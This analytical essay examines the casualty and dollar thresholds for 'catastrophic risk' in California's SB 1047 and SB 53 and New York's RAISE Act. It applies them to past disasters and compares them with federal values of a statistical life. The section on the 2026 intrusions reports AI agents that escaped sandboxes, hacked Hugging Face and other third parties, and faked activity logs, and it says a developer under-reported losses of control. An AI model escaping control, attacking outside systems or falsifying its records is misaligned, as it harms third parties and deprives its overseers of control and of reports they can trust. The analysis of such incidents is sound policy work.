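The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither state defines this phrase, but it clearly excludes trivial help. A model that only corrects the spelling in a gang's ransom notes does not contribute materially, because the attack would have gone much the same way without it. If a group has failed for a year at one step in making a nerve agent and a model solves it, the model's contribution is material even though people did everything else.

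California's standard jury instructions on negligence describe a "substantial factor" as more than a remote or trivial one, and a court might well borrow that idea. But Gluck points out that New York removed the words "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" from the RAISE Act when it adopted California's definition, and regards the new standard as broad. The change makes it difficult to argue that the new phrase includes the old requirements.

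Several parties can contribute materially to one disaster. The victim of a hack may have ignored a security update, and an outside supplier may have left a password exposed, but neither failure makes the model's contribution immaterial. The text has no rule for dividing the harm. If a model did a fifth of the work behind a $1.5 billion attack, and a fifth is material, the whole $1.5 billion counts towards the dollar test, not just $300 million. New York's amended Act, however, preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

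When a model worked with other software, the harm counted under SB 1047 only if the model had materially contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause it. Under SB 53, the model must have materially contributed to the harm itself. A model that only chose when to launch an existing virus doesn't make the virus more capable, but it may add a good deal to the damage.

### Five past disasters

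The differences between the wordings are easier to see if we suppose that a frontier model had materially contributed to each of the following events, although none actually involved one.

NotPetya was a destructive program that Russian military hackers released through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It spread around the world within hours and made the computers it infected unusable. Nobody has confirmed a death from it. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, put the total cost at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reported losses of $250 million to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

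Part of that $10 billion was lost business. The drug company Merck told investors that the attack had cost it about $260 million in sales in 2017, and about $285 million in manufacturing and recovery expenses after insurance payments. NotPetya would still pass SB 53's dollar test if just over a tenth of the estimated cost was damage to property. It was also a single incident by any sensible reading, because all the damage came from one compromised software update.

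SB 1047 set a lower figure, but its cyberattack category covered only critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state". Ukrainian banks would not have qualified, though Maersk's terminal in Los Angeles might have. The category for autonomous crime had no such limit.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that processes medical payments across the United States, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that it had paid a $22 million ransom. The company later said the attack had cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, with roughly $2.2 billion for direct response and the rest for business disruption. It estimated that the attack affected about 190 million people.

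The attack easily passes SB 1047's test of $500 million in "damage". It is a close case under SB 53. The ransom and the rebuilding of systems count, but the direct response costs also included extra medical spending after UnitedHealth suspended some of its controls on care. The public figures do not separate out property losses, so they do not show whether those losses alone exceeded $1 billion. If a court treated the stolen records as property worth $5.30 each, the theft alone would pass the test, but copied personal data is the weakest category of property loss.

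No agency has counted deaths or serious injuries from the Change Healthcare attack, although three-quarters of the hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey said that it had directly affected patient care. Delayed treatment can kill patients without it being clear which deaths the delay caused. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated from Medicare records that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021. Those deaths were spread over many attacks, so no single attack would have come close to 50. The casualty test does not require named victims, so a statistical estimate might satisfy it if one attack were large enough.

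In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines reported about $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in additional costs. There is no official count of deaths or injuries.

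Most of those losses came from interruption, which "damage to, or loss of, property" may not cover. But a computer that will not start until a technician deletes a file is arguably damaged. If each machine took $120 of staff time to fix, the repairs cost just over $1 billion. The outage therefore may or may not meet the dollar test under SB 53, and probably meets it under SB 1047. An honest mistake in an update is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, so the outage would fall outside SB 53 regardless of the dollar total. Only SB 1047's catch-all for harms of comparable severity might have covered it.

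The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the FBI. Even if all 17 were seriously injured, the total of 22 would be below both the threshold of more than 50 and New York's earlier threshold of 100. A court could have called 22 people "mass casualties" under SB 1047, though the phrase suggests a larger number.

The dollar test is harder to apply to the anthrax letters. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia added up the published costs of decontaminating postal centres, offices and other buildings, and got a total of about $320 million. The FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion. A building contaminated with anthrax spores is damaged property, so decontamination costs count under SB 53, but they come to less than a third of the threshold. The attack would meet the threshold only if other costs also counted, such as lost use of the buildings.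 The sender also posted the letters in two batches, three weeks apart. If each batch was a separate incident, neither is likely to meet the threshold.

In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people by the count that Japanese police later adopted, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. More than 5,000 people sought medical care, many of them with mild symptoms or none.

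Doctors at St Luke's International Hospital, which received more patients than any other, described 640 cases from the first day. They classed 528 as mild, mostly with eye symptoms, 107 as moderate and five as severe. If the moderate cases count as serious injuries, this hospital's patients alone put the attack over the thresholds of both 50 and 100. If only patients who needed help to breathe count, St Luke's had five, and it is much less certain whether the citywide total reaches either threshold. The attack caused little damage to property, so it could qualify only through casualties.

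| Event | Casualty test, SB 53 | Dollar test, SB 1047 ($500 million) | Dollar test, first RAISE Act ($1 billion) | Dollar test, SB 53 (more than $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Fails | Passes on amount; location of the infrastructure uncertain | Passes | Almost certainly passes |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Unknown | Passes | Probably passes | Uncertain |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No known casualties | Probably passes on amount; conduct doubtful | Probably passes on amount; conduct doubtful | Uncertain on amount; conduct fails |
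| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Fails | No dollar test for weapons | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | Passes if moderate poisoning is "serious" | No dollar test for weapons | Fails | Fails |

Of the five, only NotPetya fairly clearly reaches either figure under the current laws. The sarin attack might, depending on what "serious injury" means.

### The intrusions of 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 met the conduct part of SB 53's definition, possibly in two ways, but did not cause harm on the scale the law requires. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

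In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company found that the agents had read credentials and run their own code on a production machine, but had accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the hacking tests. It reported no effect on other customers' models or data. Nobody has reported an injury, and neither company has published a figure for the losses.

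The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists two reports of other attacks by the agent that attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reported that it had compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and Wired reported further break-ins at third-party accounts and services. These probably belong to the same incident as the Hugging Face attack, because all of them followed from one escape. Even with them included, the total damage is far below $1 billion, based on what is now public.

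Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the law firm Baker Botts concluded from the laboratories' disclosed incident reports that neither widespread deaths nor damage over $1 billion had occurred (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint claims that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Even if SB 53 allowed all 80 incidents to be added together, they would need to have caused an average of more than $12.5 million each in property losses to meet the dollar threshold. The suit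 does not depend on that threshold because it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found.

A developer may still have to report an incident that falls short of both figures. The categories for tampering with a model's weights and for loss of control each require a death or bodily injury, so neither covers a hack that hurt nobody. Gluck's comparison is misleading on this point because it lists "loss of property" as another harm that makes a loss of control reportable, and the enacted text has no such words. The Act's whistleblower provisions have a separate list of critical safety incidents that includes property damage, but only where someone has gained access to a model's weights or tampered with them. That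 list helps decide which employees the provisions protect, not what a developer must report.

The 2026 incidents would most plausibly qualify under the category for deceiving the developer. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the death and dollar figures still matter, but as a forecast of possible harm. An agent that breaks into a software company to cheat on a test may do little damage there, but the same skills and disregard for limits could do far more in a hospital network or a bank. The Hugging Face attack arguably demonstrated such a risk.

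Whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI is a separate question. Slipping through a gap in a sandbox subverts a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone, so the main evidence of deception is the activity logs that METR found the agents had faked. The Office of Emergency Services saw nothing reportable, but LawAI, which studies AI law, examined the California, New York and Illinois statutes and found the answer "far from clear".

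The category for "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is also somewhat unclear. The natural reading is that the catastrophe has happened, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. A looser reading would make any harm from a danger that could have become catastrophic reportable, even if no catastrophe followed. That would suit a law meant to give early warning, but a court would probably reject it because it would make the injury requirements in the neighbouring categories largely pointless.

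A later episode fits the deception category better in one respect, because it allegedly happened during a training run, which is not normally an evaluation, so the Act's exemption for evaluations would probably not apply. The Attorney General says in the complaint that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during the run and contacted an outside chatbot, and that the run continued for two more hours after the company detected the behaviour. The state would still have to show that the agent deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, and contacting a chatbot is weak evidence of such a risk.

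The amended RAISE Act would produce much the same results, but its 72-hour deadline gives developers less time to think. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), this period begins once a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if it has not yet worked out what the agents did or what the damage cost.

The public cannot be sure whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services accepts these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

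## Why were these numbers chosen?

No calculation behind $500 million, $1 billion, 100 people or 50 people has been found in California's committee papers, the written briefings that legislators receive before they vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed the $500 million figure in its summary of the March 2024 version of SB 1047, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) repeated it in its summary of the June draft, but neither summary includes a reason. The Assembly committee's July and September 2025 comments on SB 53 present the later figures in much the same way, apart from one sentence in July about the threshold being high.

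Wiener, the campaign groups behind the bills, or Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, may have explained the numbers in an interview, a floor debate or the memorandum that accompanied New York's bill. But any California legislator who relied on the committee's September briefing voted without seeing a reason for the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Numbers that the committees did explain

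The same committee staff gave reasons for most of the other numbers in these bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, compared SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations with the European Union's, which is a tenth as high. It also noted that SB 1047 had used 10^26. The July text of SB 53 included a legislative finding that this threshold covered the current frontier and reached only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

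In the Assembly committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047, staff used public information to examine another computing threshold. The original developer of a covered model would stay responsible for it unless another company retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, in which case that company would take over responsibility. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (small units of text). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 new examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. The original developer would therefore stay responsible even after far more retraining than it takes to change a model's behaviour, and staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range. The committee's amendments let a state body revise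 the threshold.

The revenue threshold in SB 53 has a documented source. In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to cover only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Staff wrote that Anthropic had recently used this figure in its own proposal for transparency rules, and that it would spare smaller start-ups. By September the threshold was $500 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Staff also explained dates and deadlines. For example, compulsory audits would not start until 2030, to give the market for AI auditors four years to grow, but legislators later dropped the audit requirement.

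The papers explain many other choices but not the harm figures. A likely reason is that the computing and revenue figures determine which companies must comply, so companies contested them and staff had to defend them. Companies have less to gain from disputing the harm figures, which do not determine who must comply.

### The California expert report

The most obvious place to look for a reason is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published on 17 June 2025 by the working group that Newsom convened after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Committee staff presented SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a response to the group's advice on marginal risk, the added danger a new technology brings.

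That advice can justify the list of conduct in the definition, but not a specific number of casualties. The passage that staff quoted from the report covers only whether a model makes things worse, not how much worse they must become. A model adds to the danger if it helps a novice poison three people, but not if it played no part in a disaster that killed 500.

The committee's July analysis also quotes the report on thresholds, but those passages concern which models and companies to regulate. The experts warned against relying on any single measure. They thought computing power might work best as an easy first filter for choosing which companies to examine more closely, and they wanted a way to update the threshold values and replace the measures themselves. In their letter on SB 53, three business groups quoted another passage, where the experts cautioned against thresholds based on a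 company's size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models.

The report also reproduced thresholds that developers had set for themselves. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google defined a critical level for cyberattacks as help that cuts an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Both describe what a model can do. Staff quoted no estimates of how many people would use the help, how often they would succeed or how many people each attack would hurt, all of which would be needed to estimate the number of victims.

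The dates also limit what the report could explain. SB 1047's $500 million figure predates the working group. New York's bill already contained the 100-person and $1 billion figures in March 2025, three months before the final report. Of the four figures, only the 50-person one first appeared after the report came out, and staff did not connect it to the report.

A press release from Wiener's office, on the California Senate website, quotes the report's experts as saying that evidence had grown since their March 2025 draft of models helping novices with weapons and of concerns about loss of control. This supports passing a law soon, but it would support a threshold of 20 people or 200 equally well.

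### How 100 people became 50

By 16 July 2025, Wiener had agreed to lower the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The version that set it at 100 was only eight days old. The change appears in the amendments printed with the committee's analysis for that day's hearing. The committee's September list of changes omits it because that list covers what legislators narrowed after the committee's July vote.

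Staff discussed the July amendments under headings for transparency, the revenue threshold, incident reporting, audits and penalties, but did not mention the casualty test. The only other heading is "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", which poorly describes a change that halves the number of people who must be killed or seriously injured to meet the test.

The July amendments as a whole suggest that the committee may have lowered the casualty number to get more disclosure. Staff wrote that the amendments would "tighten and strengthen" the bill. A lower number does this because it makes developers assess and disclose risks that they could otherwise have left out. The amendments would also have made more duties depend on the definition, by requiring developers to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one.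 The final Act kept only the duty to publish.

This does not explain why the dollar test stayed at $1 billion. Cutting it to $500 million would also have produced more disclosure, and would have restored the figure in SB 1047. The drafters reworded the description of the loss in the same sentence, so they evidently had not overlooked the amount. Perhaps someone accepted the lower casualty figure in return for keeping the $1 billion figure, but no document shows such a trade.

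The drafters cut the casualty figure from 100 people to 50 but left the property figure at $1 billion, which is good evidence that no formula connected the two. If they had worked out that harm to 100 people was about as bad as losing $1 billion of property, they would have had to reconsider the dollar figure when they changed the casualty figure. SB 1047 could not have used such a formula either, because its casualty test had no number.

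Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 may also have seemed too minor a change to explain. It does not clearly change whether any of the five past disasters considered earlier would qualify.

### Round numbers and a high bar

All four figures are round, which suggests that the drafters chose them by judgement, but this evidence is weak because people also round the results of careful calculations. A preference for round numbers may explain why a bill uses 100 people instead of 97, but not why it uses 100 instead of 10 or 1,000. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million figure for inflation, rounded to the nearest $100, so in its second year the figure might have looked precisely measured even though the adjustment added no support for the original amount.

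The documents offer more support for the idea that the numbers were meant to cover only extreme harm. In July 2025 staff wrote that SB 53's "high threshold" meant that "only the most dire situations are captured". A year earlier the committee had defended SB 1047 against what it called misconceptions, stressing that the bill would prohibit the use of a model "only in extreme cases" involving mass casualties or massive economic damage. SB 1047's supporters needed this point because critics were describing the bill as a threat to start-ups and open-source software. A figure of half a billion dollars makes it clear that the bill is not aimed at lesser harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot.

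However, these sentences describe the effect of a high threshold, and they come from committee staff, not the drafters of the bills. They also explain why the figures are large but not why these amounts were chosen, since $300 million or $2 billion would have conveyed much the same message.

The committee's September analysis omits the July sentence about a high threshold, although staff kept most of the passage around it. They may have thought the sentence suited a threshold of 50 people less well than one of 100, or they may just have been shortening the text. Staff wrote the sentence about a casualty test of more than 100 people, so citing it as the reason for the current figures could mislead readers.

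### Bargaining with industry

Industry bargained over these bills, but the evidence is in provisions other than the harm threshold. Legislators heavily amended SB 1047 in August 2024, with many changes along lines Anthropic had suggested. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, listed the changes at the time. They relaxed the standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", dropped a planned regulator, removed the penalty of perjury and added a $10 million floor to the rule on retraining. The negotiators were therefore willing to discuss dollar amounts, but the $500 million in the harm threshold had not changed since March.

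The letters on SB 53 follow the same pattern. The business groups objected to the revenue threshold, the 15-day reporting deadline and the $1 million fine, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. In the passages the committee quoted, they did not ask for a higher harm threshold. Anthropic supported the bill, and its letter described the covered risks without figures, as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* lists three improvements the company wanted: a computing threshold less likely to miss powerful models, more detail about testing, and rules that can change with the technology.

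Companies may have brought up the harm figures in private. The dollar test doubled between SB 1047 and SB 53, as industry would want, and Wiener had good reason to make his second bill look more modest after the veto. But the casualty test moved the other way, so if anyone bargained for 50, it was more likely the committee or the bill's supporters than the companies it regulates.

Another possibility is that industry didn't object because the threshold was already high enough. A company that expected its models never to come near 50 casualties would have no reason to lobby for raising the number to 100. In that case, the lack of objection would show only that companies found the figures tolerable, not that the figures were right.

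### Copying from one text to the next

There is much better evidence that drafters copied. In mid-2025 the New York and California bills both used the figures of 100 people and $1 billion, and they also shared a nearly identical phrase. New York's bill counted "damages to rights in money or property" and California's counted "damage to rights in money or property". Two drafters working independently are unlikely to have both come up with that phrase, though they could easily have both chosen $1 billion. The phrase was probably copied from one bill to the other or taken from a shared draft, but it is unclear which.

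Two advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. (In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes the bill and often helps to write it.) Staff acknowledged in July that SB 53 "draws inspiration" from SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the expert report, though they were explaining which developers it covers. SB 53 doubled SB 1047's dollar threshold and put a number on casualties, so copying the earlier bill cannot account for the new amounts.

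Old wording can easily survive revision, even in the committee's own papers. When staff updated their comments for the September hearing, they changed the figure from 100 people to 50 but left in the phrase about rights in money or property, which the bill no longer contained. The summary at the front of the same document has the new wording.

New York adopted California's definition in March 2026. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft used the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide when the government could block a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the threshold came from California law. Baker Botts also describes the draft as using language from California's AI laws, and Business Today's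 *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays Politico's observation that it mirrors SB 53.

Cimino also called the draft a translation of Anthropic's earlier policy framework into legislative language, in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Drafters who must quickly turn a general idea such as "catastrophic risk" into a statute have an obvious reason to use a definition that two states have already enacted.

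Lawmakers and companies can also borrow figures from each other. California took its first revenue threshold, $100 million, from Anthropic and later raised it to $500 million. According to Baker Botts's summary, Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. California counts all of a company's revenue, not just AI revenue, so the match may be a coincidence. But a reader who found $500 million in both could easily assume that each was chosen independently.

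### What a copied number is worth

Repetition makes the harm figures look better supported than they are. California's Act, New York's amended Act and Anthropic's draft all contain 50 people and $1 billion. Their agreement would be strong evidence about where the line should be if each had based its figures on a separate study. But the three count as only one choice, and nobody has published the reasoning behind it.

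Copying does give the figures some other authority, because legislators in both states voted for them and are entitled to settle a question of judgement without a formula. New York's legislators even gave up their own casualty figure to match California's. A shared definition is convenient, which is a sensible reason to match California's number, but that reason would be just as strong if California had chosen 75 people.

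Convenience can justify a harm threshold only up to a point. Either side of the road works as long as all drivers use the same one, but the level of a harm threshold has consequences. A threshold that is too high leaves serious dangers outside the law, and one that is too low burdens developers with risks that ordinary law already handles.

The right level also depends on what happens when it is crossed, and a number can be copied from one use to another without anyone asking whether it still fits. So far, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion have mainly determined which risks companies must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when a court could halt a model, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the threshold "seems very high" for this purpose. California's adoption of the figures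 does not settle whether that is right, because its legislators were not deciding when to stop a model.

Each new law that copies the figures also makes them harder to change. A legislator can defend 50 people and $1 billion by pointing to existing law, but would have to justify a change to 20 people or $300 million and accept that the states' definitions would no longer match. The first official explanation of the figures may come from the annual reports that New York's new office must publish from 2028.

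## What rate of exchange between lives and property do the figures imply?

Dividing SB 53's dollar test by its casualty test, $1 billion by 50 people, gives $20 million per person. The same division for the first RAISE Act, with its 100 people, gives $10 million. Federal agencies currently value preventing a death at roughly $12 million to $14 million, which is between the two rates. Meeting either test is enough to reach the threshold, so the definitions never exchange deaths for dollars, and the ratios do not show that legislators priced a life at $10 million and later at $20 million.

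### How agencies value preventing a death

An agency uses the value of a statistical life to compare the cost of a proposed safety rule with the deaths it would prevent. This value is the sum the agency assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk or accept in return for small increases.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the method with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all got that reduction, the group could expect one fewer death that year and would have paid $10 million in total. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, which is the individual payment divided by the reduction in risk ($100 ÷ (1/100,000)). This figure is the sum of small payments by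 many people, none of whom knows whose death the money would prevent.

Much of the evidence comes from wages. If workers accept a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for $1,420 more a year, they are accepting risk at a rate of $14.2 million per expected death. It is hard to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill, discomfort and other differences between jobs. Economists also study what people spend on safer cars and bicycle helmets, and they run surveys. The EPA's value is based on 26 studies, 21 of which used wages and five surveys.

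The EPA stresses that the result is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) likewise write in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that it is "emphatically not the value of a human life". The method therefore suits a forecast of a small risk spread over millions of people better than a list of 51 people who have died. The calculations here need only the official figures, although some people object on moral grounds to comparing any such value with property.

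### The current official values

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. That figure took effect on 20 March 2026, according to DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. The value was $9.1 million for 2012, and DOT has since raised it to reflect changes in prices and real incomes.

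The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) arrives at almost the same number separately, using a review of published studies that it commissioned. The review gave a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013, with a midpoint of $9 million. Inflation and rising earnings have since increased these figures by about 55%. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The high value is more than three times the low one, so the close agreement between the two departments' central values makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

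HHS also publishes a value per year of life, $611,000 for 2026 at a 3% discount rate, for analyses that measure changes in life expectancy. If a cyberattack on hospitals killed 50 patients who would each have lived another five years, their deaths would come to $705 million at HHS's central value per life, but to no more than about $153 million at its value per year.

The EPA's guidance gives a figure of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts are supposed to update to the year of the analysis. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) puts the agency's working figure at roughly $11.7 million. That is plausible, since consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, which alone would bring $7.4 million to nearly $12 million.

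### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on some of the deaths and illnesses that its air rules prevent. EPA (2026), the economic analysis for a rule on gas-fired turbines, says the agency "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone", meaning fine particles and smog. The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It will still count tons of pollution, and it may resume using dollar values once it is confident enough in the modelling.

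Critics accused the agency of valuing life at zero. An EPA spokesperson denied this to The Daily Beast and said that not monetising an effect is different from not valuing it. Hubbell and Krupnick object that the agency still puts a figure on industry's costs, which are also uncertain, so its analyses will lean towards weak rules. Their abstract describes the change as covering human health benefits in general, while the EPA's own text covers only the two pollutants. However, the EPA acknowledges that reducing those two pollutants accounted for most or all of the monetised benefits of many air rules. *EPA's many rollbacks of pollution protections ignore the value of lives saved* (Haggag 2026), an Environmental Defense Fund article, lists several later decisions that also left out health effects, including the agency's repeal of mercury standards for coal plants.

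The EPA did not lower its value of a statistical life. The $7.4 million figure was still on its website in late January, after the turbine rule came out. According to a law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the change affects the published analysis more than the legal standard. The AI laws depend even less on an agency's value, since a court could apply SB 53 without consulting one.

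A month later, on 24 February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had valued preventing a child's death at twice the figure for an adult, and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told it that there was "no sound rationale" for the proposal. At $14.2 million each, the deaths of 50 children come to $710 million, which is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but at double that value they come to $1.42 billion, which is above it.

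### The implied rate in each law

The first version of the RAISE Act implies a rate of exactly $10 million per person, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 implies nearly the same rate. Under the enacted SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the smallest qualifying number of people is 51, so the rate is about $19.6 million per person, which can be rounded to $20 million for any purpose the figure could serve.

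SB 1047 has no implied rate, because its casualty test was "mass casualties" rather than a number. However, an agency's value per death can be used to convert the bill's $500 million test into a number of deaths. When the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, the latest value on DOT's list was $13.2 million, for 2023, which gives 38 deaths. The 2025 value gives 35. This does not establish what "mass casualties" meant legally, but if the phrase meant several hundred deaths, the casualty test would have been far higher than the dollar test by DOT's measure.

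The table applies each official value to the figures in the state laws.

| Value used | Per death | Deaths equal to $500 million | Deaths equal to $1 billion | Value of 50 deaths | Value of 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, low | $6.6 million | 76 | 152 | $330 million | $660 million |
| EPA, as reported in the press | $11.7 million | 43 | 85 | $585 million | $1.17 billion |
| HHS, central | $14.1 million | 35 | 71 | $705 million | $1.41 billion |
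| DOT | $14.2 million | 35 | 70 | $710 million | $1.42 billion |
| HHS, high | $21.5 million | 23 | 47 | $1.08 billion | $2.15 billion |

### How halving the casualty test reversed the order

The move from 100 people to 50 changed which of the two tests requires more harm. At DOT's value, 100 deaths are worth $1.42 billion, so an incident that caused only deaths had to be worse to qualify than one that caused only property damage. Fifty deaths are worth $710 million, so under the current laws an incident that causes only property damage has to be worse.

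The same reversal happens if preventing a death is worth any amount between $10 million and $20 million. At any value in that range, 100 deaths outweigh $1 billion, but $1 billion outweighs 50 deaths. The EPA's reported figure and the central figures of DOT and HHS all lie in that range.

At HHS's low and high values, the change does not affect which test is stricter. At $6.6 million per death, even 100 deaths are worth less than $1 billion, so the dollar test was stricter both before and after the change. At $21.5 million, 50 deaths are worth slightly more than $1 billion, so the casualty test remained stricter.

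The order is also likely to reverse again without any vote, because the official values keep rising while the $1 billion stays fixed. DOT's figure has grown by about 3.5% a year since 2012. At that pace it would pass $20 million in about 2035, and 50 deaths would then outweigh $1 billion. HHS's projections, combined with inflation of 3% a year, give 2034. The implied rate would still be $20 million per death, since it depends only on the two numbers in the statute.

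### A sloping line and a rectangle

If a law used an additive scale, the implied rate would show how it trades lives against property. Such a scale counts each death as a fixed dollar amount and adds these amounts to the property damage. The law could then apply whenever the total exceeded $1 billion.

On a graph with deaths along the bottom and dollars of damage up the side, the boundary of the additive law is a straight line. With a value of $20 million per death, the line slopes down from $1 billion and no deaths to 50 deaths and no damage. Incidents above the line qualify. The slope is the rate of exchange, because each additional death lowers the property damage needed by $20 million. An incident with 10 deaths, for example, needs just over $800 million of damage.

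On the graph, the incidents that fall outside SB 53 instead fill a rectangle, with no more than 50 casualties and no more than $1 billion of damage. The top edge is flat because an incident with 10 deaths needs just as much property damage to qualify as one with none. The right-hand edge is vertical because an incident with 50 deaths is no closer to passing the casualty test with $900 million of damage than with none. The figure of $20 million per person is the slope of a diagonal joining the outer ends of these two edges, which is not part of the statute's boundary.

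Hospitals also use rules with alternative thresholds. A ward may tell its nurses to call a doctor if a patient's temperature exceeds 39°C or the heart rate exceeds 130 beats a minute. The ratio of these numbers doesn't imply that the hospital considers one degree equivalent to about three heartbeats a minute.

Someone might reply that legislators could still have had a rate in mind and written it down crudely. But no single rate fits the incidents that SB 53 includes and excludes. Suppose that the Act did rank incidents by total harm, and leave injuries aside:

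- An incident with 51 deaths and no damage qualifies, while one with 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage does not. For the 51 deaths to be worse, the one extra death must outweigh $1 billion.
- An incident with no deaths and damage of $1 billion plus one dollar also qualifies. For this to be worse than 50 deaths with $1 billion of damage, one dollar must outweigh 50 deaths, which makes each life worth less than two cents.

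A life cannot be worth both more than $1 billion and less than two cents, so the Act cannot be ranking incidents on an additive scale. Any either-or threshold with two tests of this kind would produce the same contradiction, whatever its figures.

No version of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act combines deaths and property damage into a single total. A law that did so at an exchange rate of $20 million per casualty would divide the number of casualties by 50, divide the damage by $1 billion, and apply whenever the two results added up to more than one. The earlier example of 40 deaths and $900 million of damage fails both of SB 53's tests, but it would qualify under this rule, with a score of 0.8 plus 0.9, or 1.7.

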